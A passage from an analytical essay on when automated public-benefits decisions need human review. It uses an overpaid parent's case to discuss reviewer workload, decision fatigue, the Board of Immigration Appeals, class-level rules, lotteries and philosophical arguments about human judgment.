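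|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 4% | 20,000 | 45 minutes |
| 500,000 | 20% | 100,000 | 9 minutes |
| 5 million | 20% | 1 million | 54 seconds |

In 45 minutes, a caseworker can read the overpaid parent's file, telephone the parent and write down reasons for recovering the money or waiving repayment. Nine minutes is enough to read a short file and write a sentence or two of reasons, while 54 seconds might be enough to read the first page.

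If reviewers refuse to hurry, a backlog builds up instead. At 30 minutes per file, the team can decide 30,000 cases a year. With 100,000 escalations a year, 70,000 families would still be waiting after one year and 140,000 after two. With five million cases and 20 per cent escalated, the agency would need 334 reviewers to give each file half an hour. With only its current ten, it would have to cut the escalation rate to 0.6 per cent. An agency that sets its escalation rate by its staffing, regardless of how many cases the law leaves open, may leave most of those open cases to software.

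### Rationing reviewers' time

Engineers have started to build reviewers' limits into the methods that choose which cases to escalate. Basic learning to defer assigns every review the same penalty, but a review causes more delay when the queue is long, because every later case has to wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty depend on how busy the experts are. Suppose the model's expected loss on a case is 0.3 and the reviewer's is 0.1. Review reduces the expected loss by 0.2, so it is worthwhile when the queue is short and the penalty is 0.1, but not when the queue is full and the penalty is 0.25.

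Other methods limit each person's workload. The same paper describes work by Alves and colleagues (2024), who divide cases among several experts to keep serious errors low without exceeding anyone's limit. They estimate each expert's error rate beforehand. The method in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) estimates each person's strengths as cases come in, and keeps their workload within a limit over the long run.

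This is sensible when a case has a right answer and the only question is who is more likely to find it. It works badly for the overpaid parent, because a parent whose file arrives on Friday would get the software's decision, while one with an identical file on Monday would get a caseworker. The agency would do better to let open cases wait, as long as the reviewers eventually catch up. If the software holds back the demand for 3,000 euros until a caseworker is free, the treasury loses little and the family keeps its money in the meantime.

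### Rare problems and tired reviewers

A higher escalation rate also changes what reviewers expect to find. If the software escalates 20 per cent of cases instead of 4, most of the extra cases will probably be clear, so few of the files reviewers see will need careful thought.

People searching images for a target, such as a weapon in X-rays of luggage, miss more targets when targets are rare. In the first experiment on this effect, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could distinguish targets about as well when they were rare, but were much more inclined to answer that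 nothing was there (g = −1.80). Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the published average may be too high. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, link the misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Caseworkers get no such feedback on open cases, and without it the opposite can happen. In some classification tasks, people stretched a category to include weaker examples as clear ones became rarer. A caseworker who rarely sees a family in serious hardship might overlook one, or might start to count mild hardship as serious. It is hard to predict which, because reading a benefits file is very different from searching a picture.

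The evidence that people decide worse as the day goes on is weaker than its reputation suggests. The best-known study found that Israeli judges granted parole more often in the morning and after a food break. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics later in their shifts. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many. But critics of the parole study think it overestimated the effect, and in studies like these the later cases may have differed from the earlier ones.

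Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, addressed this problem by studying nurses on Sweden's medical advice line, where chance largely determines who takes a call. They fixed their analysis in advance and compared morning and afternoon staff while their shifts overlapped, and calls just before and just after breaks. Tired nurses neither fell back on their usual rating more often nor rated calls as more urgent to be safe, as they should have if fatigue mattered. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect.

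The Swedish study is better designed than most of those on the other side, so an agency probably doesn't need to worry much about what time of day a caseworker opens the parent's file. But being alert doesn't make up for having only 54 seconds to spend on it.

Some of the best evidence on the effect of caseload itself comes from American courts. From 2002, a surge of immigration cases increased the workload of two federal appeals courts by more than 40 per cent but barely affected the others. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) found that these two courts then began to overrule lower courts less often in civil appeals. The surge had nothing to do with the civil cases, so the judges seem to have coped with the extra work by leaving more decisions as they were. The equivalent for a busy caseworker is to approve whatever the software proposes.

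### The Board of Immigration Appeals after 2002

The surge came from the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions within the US Department of Justice. The Board had long decided most appeals in panels of three and given written reasons. A 1999 reform let single members uphold some routine decisions without an opinion, though the Board did not at first do this in asylum cases. The Board then completed 53 per cent more cases than in the previous year.

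In 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft went much further, having single members decide most appeals, including asylum appeals, and giving the Board 180 days to clear a backlog of about 55,000 cases. The advocacy group Human Rights First calculated that each member would have to decide 32 cases every working day, or one every 15 minutes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed*, one member signed more than 50 decisions on 31 October 2002, nearly one every ten minutes in a nine-hour day. The Justice Department objected that the date on a decision is the day the Board posted it. Privately, Board members did not dispute that some of them decided as many as 50 cases a day.

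The share of appeals the Board rejected rose from 59 per cent in October 2001 to 86 per cent a year later. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that the share of asylum applicants who won their appeal or had their case sent back for reconsideration fell from 37 per cent in the 2001 fiscal year to 11 per cent in 2005. Among applicants without a lawyer, it fell from 26 per cent to 6 per cent.

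The law professor Stephen Legomsky told Congress in 2008 that the new rules gave members "a real incentive to affirm" deportation orders (*Written Testimony of Stephen H. Legomsky*). A member who reversed a judge's decision had to write an opinion, which took time, whereas approving the decision usually required no explanation. Polish job-centre staff faced the same imbalance when they considered an override.

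Besides being short of time, members were under pressure because Ashcroft was about to cut the Board from 23 members to 11. Those he removed were the ones who had ruled most often for immigrants. Some members had become much less likely to rule for immigrants even before he announced the names. We can't tell how much of the decline came from haste, from fear, or from the change of membership, and Legomsky accepts that the cause is hard to prove.

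The Department of Justice (2002) defended the reform by quoting a retired Board member's testimony that the overwhelming majority of immigration judges' decisions were correct. This testimony is hard to reconcile with the Board's recent record of ruling for more than a third of asylum applicants. The Department later maintained that every appeal received the time it needed.

The reform also moved much of the work to the federal courts, where people challenged about 200 of the Board's decisions a month in February 2002 and more than 1,000 a month by April 2004. It did not permanently solve the backlog either. The News International's *US judge blocks Trump bid to fast-track immigration appeal dismissals* reports 202,946 pending appeals at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, compared with 37,285 a decade earlier.

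In February 2026 the Department issued a rule under which the Board would dismiss appeals by default unless its members voted to hear them. A judge struck down the core of the rule in March because the Department had not consulted the public first. *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (NoticeWatch, 2026) reports that the Department published a final version after considering comments, and that it is due to take effect on 17 December 2026. The final rule instructs the Board to quickly dismiss any case that raises no "novel" issue, according to *Immigration Board Finalizes Plan To Quickly Dismiss Appeals* (Briseño, 2026).

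Like novelty rejection in software, this approach misses questions that are common but still open. Filtering for novelty makes sense only after someone with authority has answered the familiar questions.

### Workload quotas and planted cases

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, helps EU institutions assess their own arrangements. It recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during review, and rest periods after demanding decisions. For decisions with legal effects, it also recommends independent checks by more than one person and a documented way to break ties.

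Following this advice takes a lot of staff time. A second independent reviewer would cut the agency's 45 minutes per person to 22 and a half. The checklist also suggests auditing a sample of decisions, such as 10 per cent. For 500,000 cases, that means 50,000 audits, which at five minutes each would take more than a quarter of the team's year. A quota also leaves open what happens to the cases above it. If the software decides them, the quota protects the caseworkers, but the parents in those cases lose human review.

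To keep reviewers attentive, the checklist recommends regularly planting anomalies and recording how quickly and accurately people respond. Airports do something similar when they project an image of a gun into the X-ray of a real bag. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, in which 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Only one in ten ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

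But the planted cases have to resemble the real ones. In a second experiment, students searched for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the planted displays. An agency that plants files with misplaced decimal points should not expect its caseworkers to get better at noticing hardship. It can plant files with plainly unlawful suggestions to check whether caseworkers are reading. An open case, however, contains no hidden error to find, so no planted file can measure how well someone weighs a family's livelihood against public money.

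The checklist also warns that a system is poorly designed if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, and that nobody should put it into use until the risks are under control. This is good advice about errors, but it could mislead an agency that escalates 20 per cent of its cases because the word "unreasonable" doesn't settle them. Better software wouldn't make the statute clearer, and the quickest way to reduce the rate would be to let the software decide those cases without telling anyone.

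### The same case before different reviewers

More time per case would not make reviewers agree. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues (*Refugee Roulette*) studied 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges, along with many by asylum officers. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88 per cent. In one regional asylum office, some officers accepted no Chinese applicants while others accepted up to 68 per cent. Judges and officers received cases largely at random, so differences between the applicants can hardly explain gaps that wide. Grant rates also varied with the judge's gender and previous work.

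Open norms can't explain all of the differences between judges. Asylum judges also have to decide whether they believe the applicant, which is a question of fact, and some may have misapplied the law. But even perfectly trained judges would differ on cases that the law leaves open.

One remedy for inconsistency is to have three caseworkers vote on each file. Suppose each caseworker, chosen at random, has a 70 per cent chance of deciding to recover a parent's debt. If one caseworker handles each file, two parents with identical cases get different outcomes with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent. A panel of three would recover the debt 78.4 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), which lowers the chance of different outcomes to about 34 per cent. This is a modest gain for three times the staff. Panels help least when caseworkers are most divided. If caseworkers are evenly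 split, a panel is equally likely to decide either way, and parents with identical cases still get different outcomes half the time.

How much this matters is debatable. Neither caseworker has broken the law, and the parent who has to repay has not lost anything the statute guaranteed. Yet the parent can reasonably ask why the family next door kept its 3,000 euros, and the only reason is that a different caseworker handled that file. Legomsky, in a reply to *Refugee Roulette* described in Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, cautioned against drastic responses and argued that some inconsistency may have to be accepted. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues don't want quotas for judges either, and recommend better training and a more independent appeals body. Training should help where judges have misunderstood the law, but trainers can't teach the answer to an open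 question until somebody has chosen one.

### Settling a type of case once

A class-level decision is one human decision that settles how an agency will treat a whole type of case. A body with legal authority over the question considers the type, chooses among the lawful outcomes, and publishes the resulting rule with its reasons. For example, it might decide that the agency will waive any debt the agency caused if repayment would push the household below the subsistence level. Software can then apply the rule, as American states do with blanket waivers.

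Deciding cases by type can save a lot of time. Suppose 12,000 of the agency's 20,000 escalated cases fall into 40 recurring types. If a small panel uses 20 hours of staff time on each type, it needs 48,000 minutes. Deciding those cases one by one, at 45 minutes each, would take 540,000. The panel's work leaves 852,000 of the team's 900,000 minutes for the other 8,000 cases, or about 106 minutes each instead of 45. Families within each type also get the same outcome, whoever is on duty.

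An October 2026 study of kidney transplants applies a similar idea to software that has learned its own rules. In America, nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors never reach a patient, often because they deteriorate before anyone accepts them. Organisations normally offer each kidney to patients in order of priority. They can skip patients to place a difficult kidney faster, but this is unfair to those patients.

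In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) built a system that recommends when to depart from the order in which patients are offered a kidney. It estimates the probability *p* that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping to the order has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, for the risk of wasting the kidney. Departing from it has an expected loss of *βp*, where *β* is how bad it is to skip patients needlessly compared with wasting a kidney. The system should therefore recommend keeping to the order when *p* is at least 1/(1 + *β*). If *β* is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

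Two models made of readable rules each estimate *p* with a margin of error. One rule, for instance, covers kidneys with a good quality score from donors whose blood contained a lot of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The system makes a recommendation only if at least one model's whole margin of error lies on one side of the threshold and the other model does not support the opposite recommendation. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, the system made recommendations for 93.5 per cent and deferred the rest.

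All the resolved cases came from 113 rules, so Pollack and colleagues suggest that clinicians check the rules instead of the 21,574 organs. At 45 minutes each, that would take about 85 hours instead of 16,000. In the study, an AI agent based on GPT-6 checked the rules against medical research. It provisionally kept 62 rules, referred 43 to doctors for decisions on individual organs, and proposed reversing eight. Six of those eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys may do better than clinicians assumed in the past. Clinicians still need to check the audit, but it shows that a rule can be specific enough to dispute.

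For open questions, the most important choice is the value of *β*, which is not in any of the 113 rules. A kidney with a *p* of 0.6 leaves the normal order when *β* is 0.5 and stays in it when *β* is 1. Choosing between these values requires judging how much fairness to waiting patients is worth, which medical research cannot determine. Whoever sets *β* makes a class-level decision about every kidney. Pollack and colleagues used 0.5 for their main analysis and suggested that studies of clinicians and organ-placement staff could inform the choice.

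### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moderates far more posts than any group of people could review carefully. In 2020 it set up the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts who review a few of its moderation decisions. By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than a million appeals and the Board had decided 20 cases. The Board picks cases likely to affect many other posts. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post and, where feasible, apply it to identical posts in similar contexts. Meta must also respond to the Board's wider policy recommendations, but it does not have to follow them.

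One of those recommendations concerned "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta treated the word as praise, so it removed posts that used it for anyone on its list of dangerous people. This led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. But "shaheed" has several meanings, and people also use it in news reports and academic discussion. In March 2024 the Board advised Meta to remove such posts only if they also contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, or broke another rule. Meta agreed that July to end its blanket ban. Moderators might not have been free to make such exceptions themselves, and if they had been, thousands of them with seconds for each post would have made them inconsistently.

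Another case, which the Board decided in September 2022, shows how one person's mistake can become a rule. A Meta reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of images that software removes automatically. The software then took the cartoon down wherever people had posted it. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98 per cent won, but each successful appeal corrected only one post, and Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

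### Losing the individual case

A class-level decision puts the overpaid parent at a disadvantage because the panel that wrote the rule never saw this family's file. It may not have considered the fact that matters most, such as a disabled child whose care costs don't appear in the income records. The parent could argue that "unreasonable" in the statute means unreasonable for this family, regardless of what is true for most similar families.

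The strength of this objection depends on what the parent would get instead. If the alternative is a caseworker who spends 45 minutes on the file and calls to ask about the child, the parent loses a great deal. A caseworker with 54 seconds would probably miss the care costs anyway, and the parent would also risk drawing a strict reviewer. With a published rule, the parent can at least see what the panel considered and point out what it missed.

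The agency can also allow exceptions, as the English rule against fettering discretion already requires public bodies to do. The parent says what is different about the case, and a caseworker decides whether the rule should apply. If 600 of the 12,000 families covered by a rule do this, the caseworkers have 8,600 files to decide instead of 8,000, and still have 99 minutes for each.

If caseworkers may make exceptions to the rule whenever they find its result "unreasonable", they are again answering the question that the panel was supposed to settle, and identical families will again get different outcomes. A narrower test would allow an exception only if the file contains something important that the panel did not consider. Caseworkers are more likely to agree about that, because they can compare the file with the panel's published reasons. The parent with the disabled child would pass this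 test, but a parent whose only argument is that the panel gave too little weight to ordinary hardship would have to challenge the rule itself.

The agency should therefore count the exceptions and look at the reasons for them. If caseworkers grant 20 of the 600, the rule probably suits most of the families it covers. If they grant 400 and most of those families have a disabled child, the panel has left something out. It should rewrite the rule and reopen the cases of similar families who never asked for an exception.

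## What a human decision adds when no answer is best

An agency that publishes rules for common types of case will still meet families whose cases no rule covers yet. Suppose the overpaid parent is one of them and the statute allows both recovery and a waiver. A caseworker who spends 45 minutes on the file can't reach a more correct decision than someone who flips a coin. The agency's software could even pick an outcome at random in a second and send the letter. There are at least five arguments for having a person choose anyway.

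### The case for tossing a coin

The parent's surname, the software's suggestions and the manager's target for recovered money can't affect a coin flip. The parent's outcome already depends partly on chance, because it varies with who is on duty. If the coin were weighted to match how often caseworkers choose each option, identical families would get different outcomes just as often as they do now, but everyone would know the odds.

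Some philosophers think that chance can also be fair. John Broome holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients need the same kidney, Broome would hold a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims, so that the patient who loses has at least had a proportionate chance. *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims* (Kirkpatrick and Eastwood, 2014) argues against this account. Quantifying claims is a serious problem for officials. Claims with strengths of 3 and 2 would get chances of 60 and 40 per cent, but nobody has a scale that produces such numbers. Equal claims avoid this problem, because two parents with the same debts, rent and children should have the same chance, however strong their claims are.

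But the agency doesn't have to disappoint one parent to help another, as a hospital with one kidney does. If it tossed a coin for each of 500 open cases, it would waive about 250 debts and collect the rest, although it could have treated all 500 families the same way. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues against Broome that the fairness of a lottery counts only after the fairness of the outcomes, so a fairer draw can never make up for a less fair result. If that is right, one rule for all 500 families is better than 500 tosses. If the statute permits partial waivers, the agency could also collect 1,500 euros from every family instead of 3,000 from half of them. A lottery makes most sense if the budget covers only 250 waivers and the law forbids splitting them.

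Some states select immigrants by lottery, partly to keep officials' prejudices out of the decision. In *Lotteries and Immigration*, Al Hashmi concludes that lotteries are not ideal for this purpose, or for fairness or diversity. In a benefits agency, a draw would remove prejudice only from the last step, because officials or software would still decide which families' cases have no best answer and so go into the draw.

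### What a person might notice

Software uses only the information its designers allowed for. Something else about a family may affect what is reasonable, and a person who reads the file or telephones the parent can notice it and respond. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) gives this as a reason to keep a "screen-level bureaucrat" available, who can consider mitigating circumstances that an algorithm could not.

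Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into the result. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) discusses her case but doubts that such cases justify a general right to human review. Reviewers also overturn correct decisions, and the people who appeal may be those with more money or education, not necessarily those with better information. If the software lacks a relevant feature, Huq would rather add it for everyone than correct one decision at a time.

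People may also notice less than the argument assumes. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple decision trees with a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions, so judges may in practice consider very little of the information they are free to use.

The best reply is that rare features matter too. A decision tree can predict most of a judge's decisions and still miss the few in which the judge spotted something unusual. Adding features to the software helps with recurring circumstances, such as high rent, but nobody can list every circumstance that might make recovery unreasonable. Huq points out that unexpected facts are irrelevant where the law already specifies which facts count. The word "unreasonable" does not specify which facts count, although Huq expects that officials who apply such a word often enough will develop sub-rules for most situations.

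This argument supports using a caseworker to check whether a case is open, but it gives no reason to prefer a caseworker to a coin flip once we know it is. If a child's care costs make recovery unreasonable, the case had an answer all along and the caseworker found it. But in an open case, the law still allows either outcome after the caseworker has noticed everything relevant, so the caseworker has no better answer to find.

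### Commitment, and whose it is

Ruth Chang's argument is about the choice itself. It combines claims from Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, with others from an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*. Applied to the parent, it goes like this:

1. Recovery and a waiver are on a par: comparable, but neither better nor equally good.
2. When options are on a par, the way they compare never makes it permissible to toss a coin.
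3. A person can commit to one option, and the commitment creates a new reason to choose it.
4. A machine cannot make that commitment for us.
5. The machine should therefore stop and let a person choose.

Chang illustrates commitment with a choice between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher. Committing to philosophy gives someone more reason to be a philosopher than a lawyer. People can also drift into whichever option is easiest, which Chang thinks would be a shame.

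The first premise is the weakest. Chang accepts that an arbitrary choice is permissible if the options are incomparable, if a vague word makes it indeterminate which to choose, or if the chooser is uncertain. Joseph Raz would call the parent's options incomparable, and Broome would say that "better" is vague. If either is right, Chang's view allows the software to choose arbitrarily. An agency would therefore have to settle a long dispute about the nature of value to know whether it needed a caseworker.

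A cautious agency could treat every open case as if the options were on a par. This avoids a mistake if they are and only wastes some time if they are not. Five hundred cases a year at 45 minutes each take 375 hours, a quarter of one reviewer's time. That seems reasonable, but an agency with a million open cases could not spend that long on each. It might also point out that Chang rules out tossing a coin only on the basis of how the options compare. Chang treats saving time as a separate kind of reason, so the argument does not show that a lack of staff could never justify a coin toss.

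Wang rejects the second premise for minor choices. Wang thinks someone who finds neither Lisbon nor Barcelona the better place for a holiday may toss a coin, even though the cities aren't equally good. Wang agrees with Chang that tossing a coin often seems wrong for serious choices. A decision about 3,000 euros is serious for a family that struggles to pay its rent.

It is also unclear whose commitment should count. Chang's examples mostly concern people choosing for themselves. In the interview, Chang compares leaving hard choices to AI with obeying well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor. Medicine might be a good career, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. A caseworker who commits to recovery on a family's behalf seems similar to those parents.

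The overpaid parent can't make the whole decision either, because the money belongs to the public. Someone who acts for the public should decide whether to collect the debt at all. But some lawful options differ only in how the burden falls on the family, and in choosing among those, the parent's own commitment should count. The agency could offer 20 instalments of 150 euros starting now, or 15 of 200 euros starting in three months, and let the parent choose.

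Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, doubt that a robot's designers have the standing to make such commitments. They compare designers to people at a meeting who can influence what happens but lack the chair's power to run the meeting. A commitment programmed in advance also creates new hard choices. An agency that commits to waivers over immediate recovery will eventually have to compare a waiver with recovery delayed by a year. Laitinen and Sahlgren think the simpler option of treating both as good enough and tossing a coin deserves further consideration.

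Their objection has less force against a benefits agency than against a robot's designer, because the agency may have legal authority to commit itself to a policy. If a new hard choice appears later, the agency can go back to the people who made the policy. Chang's own research project has a similar arrangement. In the hiring system described in Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, software flags a hard choice, and a hiring committee decides which values matter most and helps shape how the algorithm works from then on. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models, so it can't yet show how well this would work in a real office.

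### Picking an option and resolving the choice

Wang distinguishes picking an option from resolving a hard choice. An agent that picks an option still doesn't prefer it. To resolve the choice, the agent must come to prefer one option by deliberating, without learning new facts.

Wang's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. If the student deliberated and decided to fight, he would have changed his priorities and, to some extent, himself, whereas a coin flip could have led him to fight without changing either.

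Software can easily pick an option, for example by drawing a random number or applying fixed weights. But Wang argues that no known technology lets a system revise its own objectives as people do. Some systems can adjust them a little, but only through procedures that people designed for their own purposes. Wang calls this the resolution problem, and it would remain even if an ensemble of scoring models detected every hard choice perfectly.

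Wang is undecided about whether anyone should try to solve it. A system that could change what it values might pursue goals that people don't share, and its decisions would probably be harder to explain. People may also want to keep some choices between values for themselves. However, a person can't take over every hard choice in a self-driving car, and a random pick may be the wrong way to make a serious one. Wang therefore offers considerations for choosing among a person, a random pick and a more autonomous machine, but doesn't recommend one for every case.

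The overpaid parent may have no reason to want a caseworker to resolve the case in this sense. Sartre's student was deciding about his own life. If a caseworker came to care more about public money while thinking about the file, the parent could reasonably object that 3,000 euros should not depend on a change in one official's priorities. Wang's idea seems to fit an institution better, because an agency can debate how much livelihoods matter, change its priorities and apply them to every family.

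### Someone to answer for the decision

A public body that demands money from people owes them reasons, and somebody should have to defend those reasons and face the consequences if they are bad. There are no reasons behind a coin flip, and software can't be disciplined or voted out, which would mean that a person must decide. Wang adds that when the choice is random, the outcome doesn't depend on the decision-maker's thinking, which partly releases them from accountability.

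Huq answers that officials often act without giving reasons, for example when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. Automated decisions also have reasons behind them, because people chose the software's aims and data beforehand. A signature doesn't guarantee that the signer did the reasoning. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, which would cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review and sign each draft. Agreeing with the draft would be less trouble than revising it, because the state would investigate the discrepancy if the referee made changes.

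Decisions in open cases are also harder to explain. The caseworker can say why recovery was lawful, but a colleague could have given equally good reasons for a waiver. An honest letter would say that the law allowed both and that the caseworker gave more weight to fairness towards people who had repaid similar debts. This explanation helps the parent, who can dispute that weighting, whereas a coin toss would leave no reasoning to dispute.

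But the same reason applies to the next family with the same facts. Huq notes that people who give reasons commit themselves to something general. Caseworkers who consistently apply the reasons in their own letters will gradually create a rule, and the agency could write that rule openly instead.

Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic accountability and public reason*, argues that organisations owe people justifications for what their automated systems decide. Binns proposes public reason as the standard, a democratic ideal that justifications should appeal to principles people with different moral views can accept. The people who wrote a rule can meet that standard without choosing each outcome themselves, though even an agency that decided cases by coin toss would have to justify using that method.

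### Judges who can be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who judge others should be liable to be judged in turn. A juror knows that a change of luck could put them in the defendant's place. The verdict is a kind of self-rule because the people who judge also live under the judgment. A machine will never owe a benefits agency 3,000 euros, so it could never be in the parent's place. On this view, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would keep some judgments for people even if machines became better in every practical respect.

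Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that exchangeable roles matter because of the ends they serve, and that a system with AI judges might serve those ends in another way. For instance, if the point is to discourage harsh rules, it may be enough that legislators and their families have to live under the same rules. The argument from exchangeable roles also seems stronger for juries of ordinary citizens than for benefits offices. A caseworker with a secure salary could in theory receive an overpayment, but may find it hard to imagine being unable to repay it.

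In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that a judge who could be in the other person's place is more able to show mercy, which they think no one can automate even in principle. Software could waive debts at random or for people below some income, but on their view that would not be mercy. Huq objects that mercy is a gift, and nobody has a right to a gift. The parent may not need mercy anyway. The statute forbids unreasonable recovery, so the parent is asking the agency to apply the law, which is a stronger position than asking for mercy.

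Reuben Binns makes a related argument in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022). Binns defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. German lawyers call this *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. Software that learns from past cases works by generalising, so Binns concludes that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice.

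Individual justice can conflict with treating like cases alike. A caseworker who refuses to compare the parent with anyone else cannot notice that the family next door kept its money. Binns also sees a risk that a system will provide individual justice unevenly, because any case the software doesn't send to a person misses out on it. Huq adds that software can consider individual circumstances, while officials often rely on generalisations.

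Huq also doubts that a human decision is more dignified. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine their life, and might prefer a machine that doesn't judge them. That is plausible for a hurried interview in a crowded office. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, warn against treating human failings as a general reason to let machines decide, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. A caseworker who listens to the parent gives them something software does not, even if the agency still recovers the money. But listening doesn't make either outcome better supported than the other.

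### Authority on loan from the public

When the legislature wrote "unreasonable", it left a choice open and gave a public office the power to make it. Officials hold that power on behalf of the voters who elected the legislature, and nobody gave it to a software company. If a programmer sets the weight on public money at 0.51 and every open case then ends in recovery, the programmer has made a choice that the law entrusted to the office. Tossing a coin without permission would also abandon the task that the legislature gave the office.

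This argument applies however capable the machine is, because a language model might weigh livelihood against public money more thoughtfully than any caseworker and still have no right to decide between them.

One objection is that a legislature can authorise a procedure as well as a person. Austria's new law lets ministries list matters for software to decide, including some that involve discretion. Parliament could also require a lottery by law. Decisions made by software or by lot would then carry public authority, provided the constitution allowed it.

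Requiring a human mental process for a decision to count can even harm the people the requirement should protect. Huggins (2021) examines how well administrative law, which developed on the assumption that people make decisions, fits decisions by computers. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 Australian case, a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that seemed to say a lump-sum payment would clear his debt, including the interest. The tax office later said the letter was a mistake. Most of the judges held that the letter contained no binding decision about the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. Justice Kerr dissented, observing that complex decisions without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional".

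Defenders of the argument from authority can accept all this. A law that authorises software to decide is a human decision, and an official who adopts a rule under that law uses power delegated by the public. These defenders object only when a choice about values passes to a programmer or a trained model without authorisation. Some statutes, however, require an official to consider each family separately, and in those cases a general rule isn't enough.

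### Huq's right to a better machine

Huq's main conclusion is that people should have no general right to a human decision. They should perhaps have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system with sound data that meets good professional standards and respects privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads Huq as asking for better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

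Part of Huq's evidence comes from American criminal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Some studies also found that racial disparities grew. These findings are a good reason not to assume that more human discretion makes a system fairer, including in open cases.

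Open cases have no right answer to calibrate a machine against, so a better decision has to mean one made fairly and by someone entitled to make it.

Huq largely accepts this limit, conceding that machine decisions are inappropriate where the question has an ethical or normative component, and that many of the questions courts now decide have one. Much of Huq's case against a right to a human decision therefore concerns decisions unlike the parent's.

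The concession may not last. Huq bases it on what the technology can do, explicitly not on moral principles, and in 2020 Huq had in mind systems that learn to predict outcomes from past data. Language models can now discuss competing values and draft rulings, so an agency might say that the technical obstacle is gone. Wang's resolution problem may partly answer this, but the argument from authority is more secure, because greater capability doesn't give a model the right to decide.

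### A person in every case, or people who set the rule

Some of these arguments would be satisfied by a class-level decision, with software applying the resulting rule.

| Reason to involve a person | Does it require a person in every open case? |
|---|---|
| Noticing what the system lacks | Someone must be able to look before the agency treats the case as covered |
| Commitment | No, if a public body can commit itself for the whole type |
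| Answering for the decision | No, if identifiable people defend the rule and hear complaints |
| Being open to judgment | No, if the rule-makers live under the rule, though mercy needs a person each time |
| Attention to the individual | Yes |
| Delegated authority | Only if the law requires an official to decide each case |

Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches a compatible view from European data protection law. *The Right to a Human Decision* argues that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has achieved none of its aims, including accuracy and dignity, and proposes involving people "before, after, and above the loop". In a benefits agency, people could set the rule before any letters go out, hear objections afterwards, and have the power to change the rule if it works badly.

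Individual attention is the hardest thing to provide this way, and an agency that values it has to give reviewers enough time for each file. If it can't do that for everyone, it could let parents ask for an official beforehand, as German taxpayers can in their returns. Many won't ask, which leaves more time for those who do.

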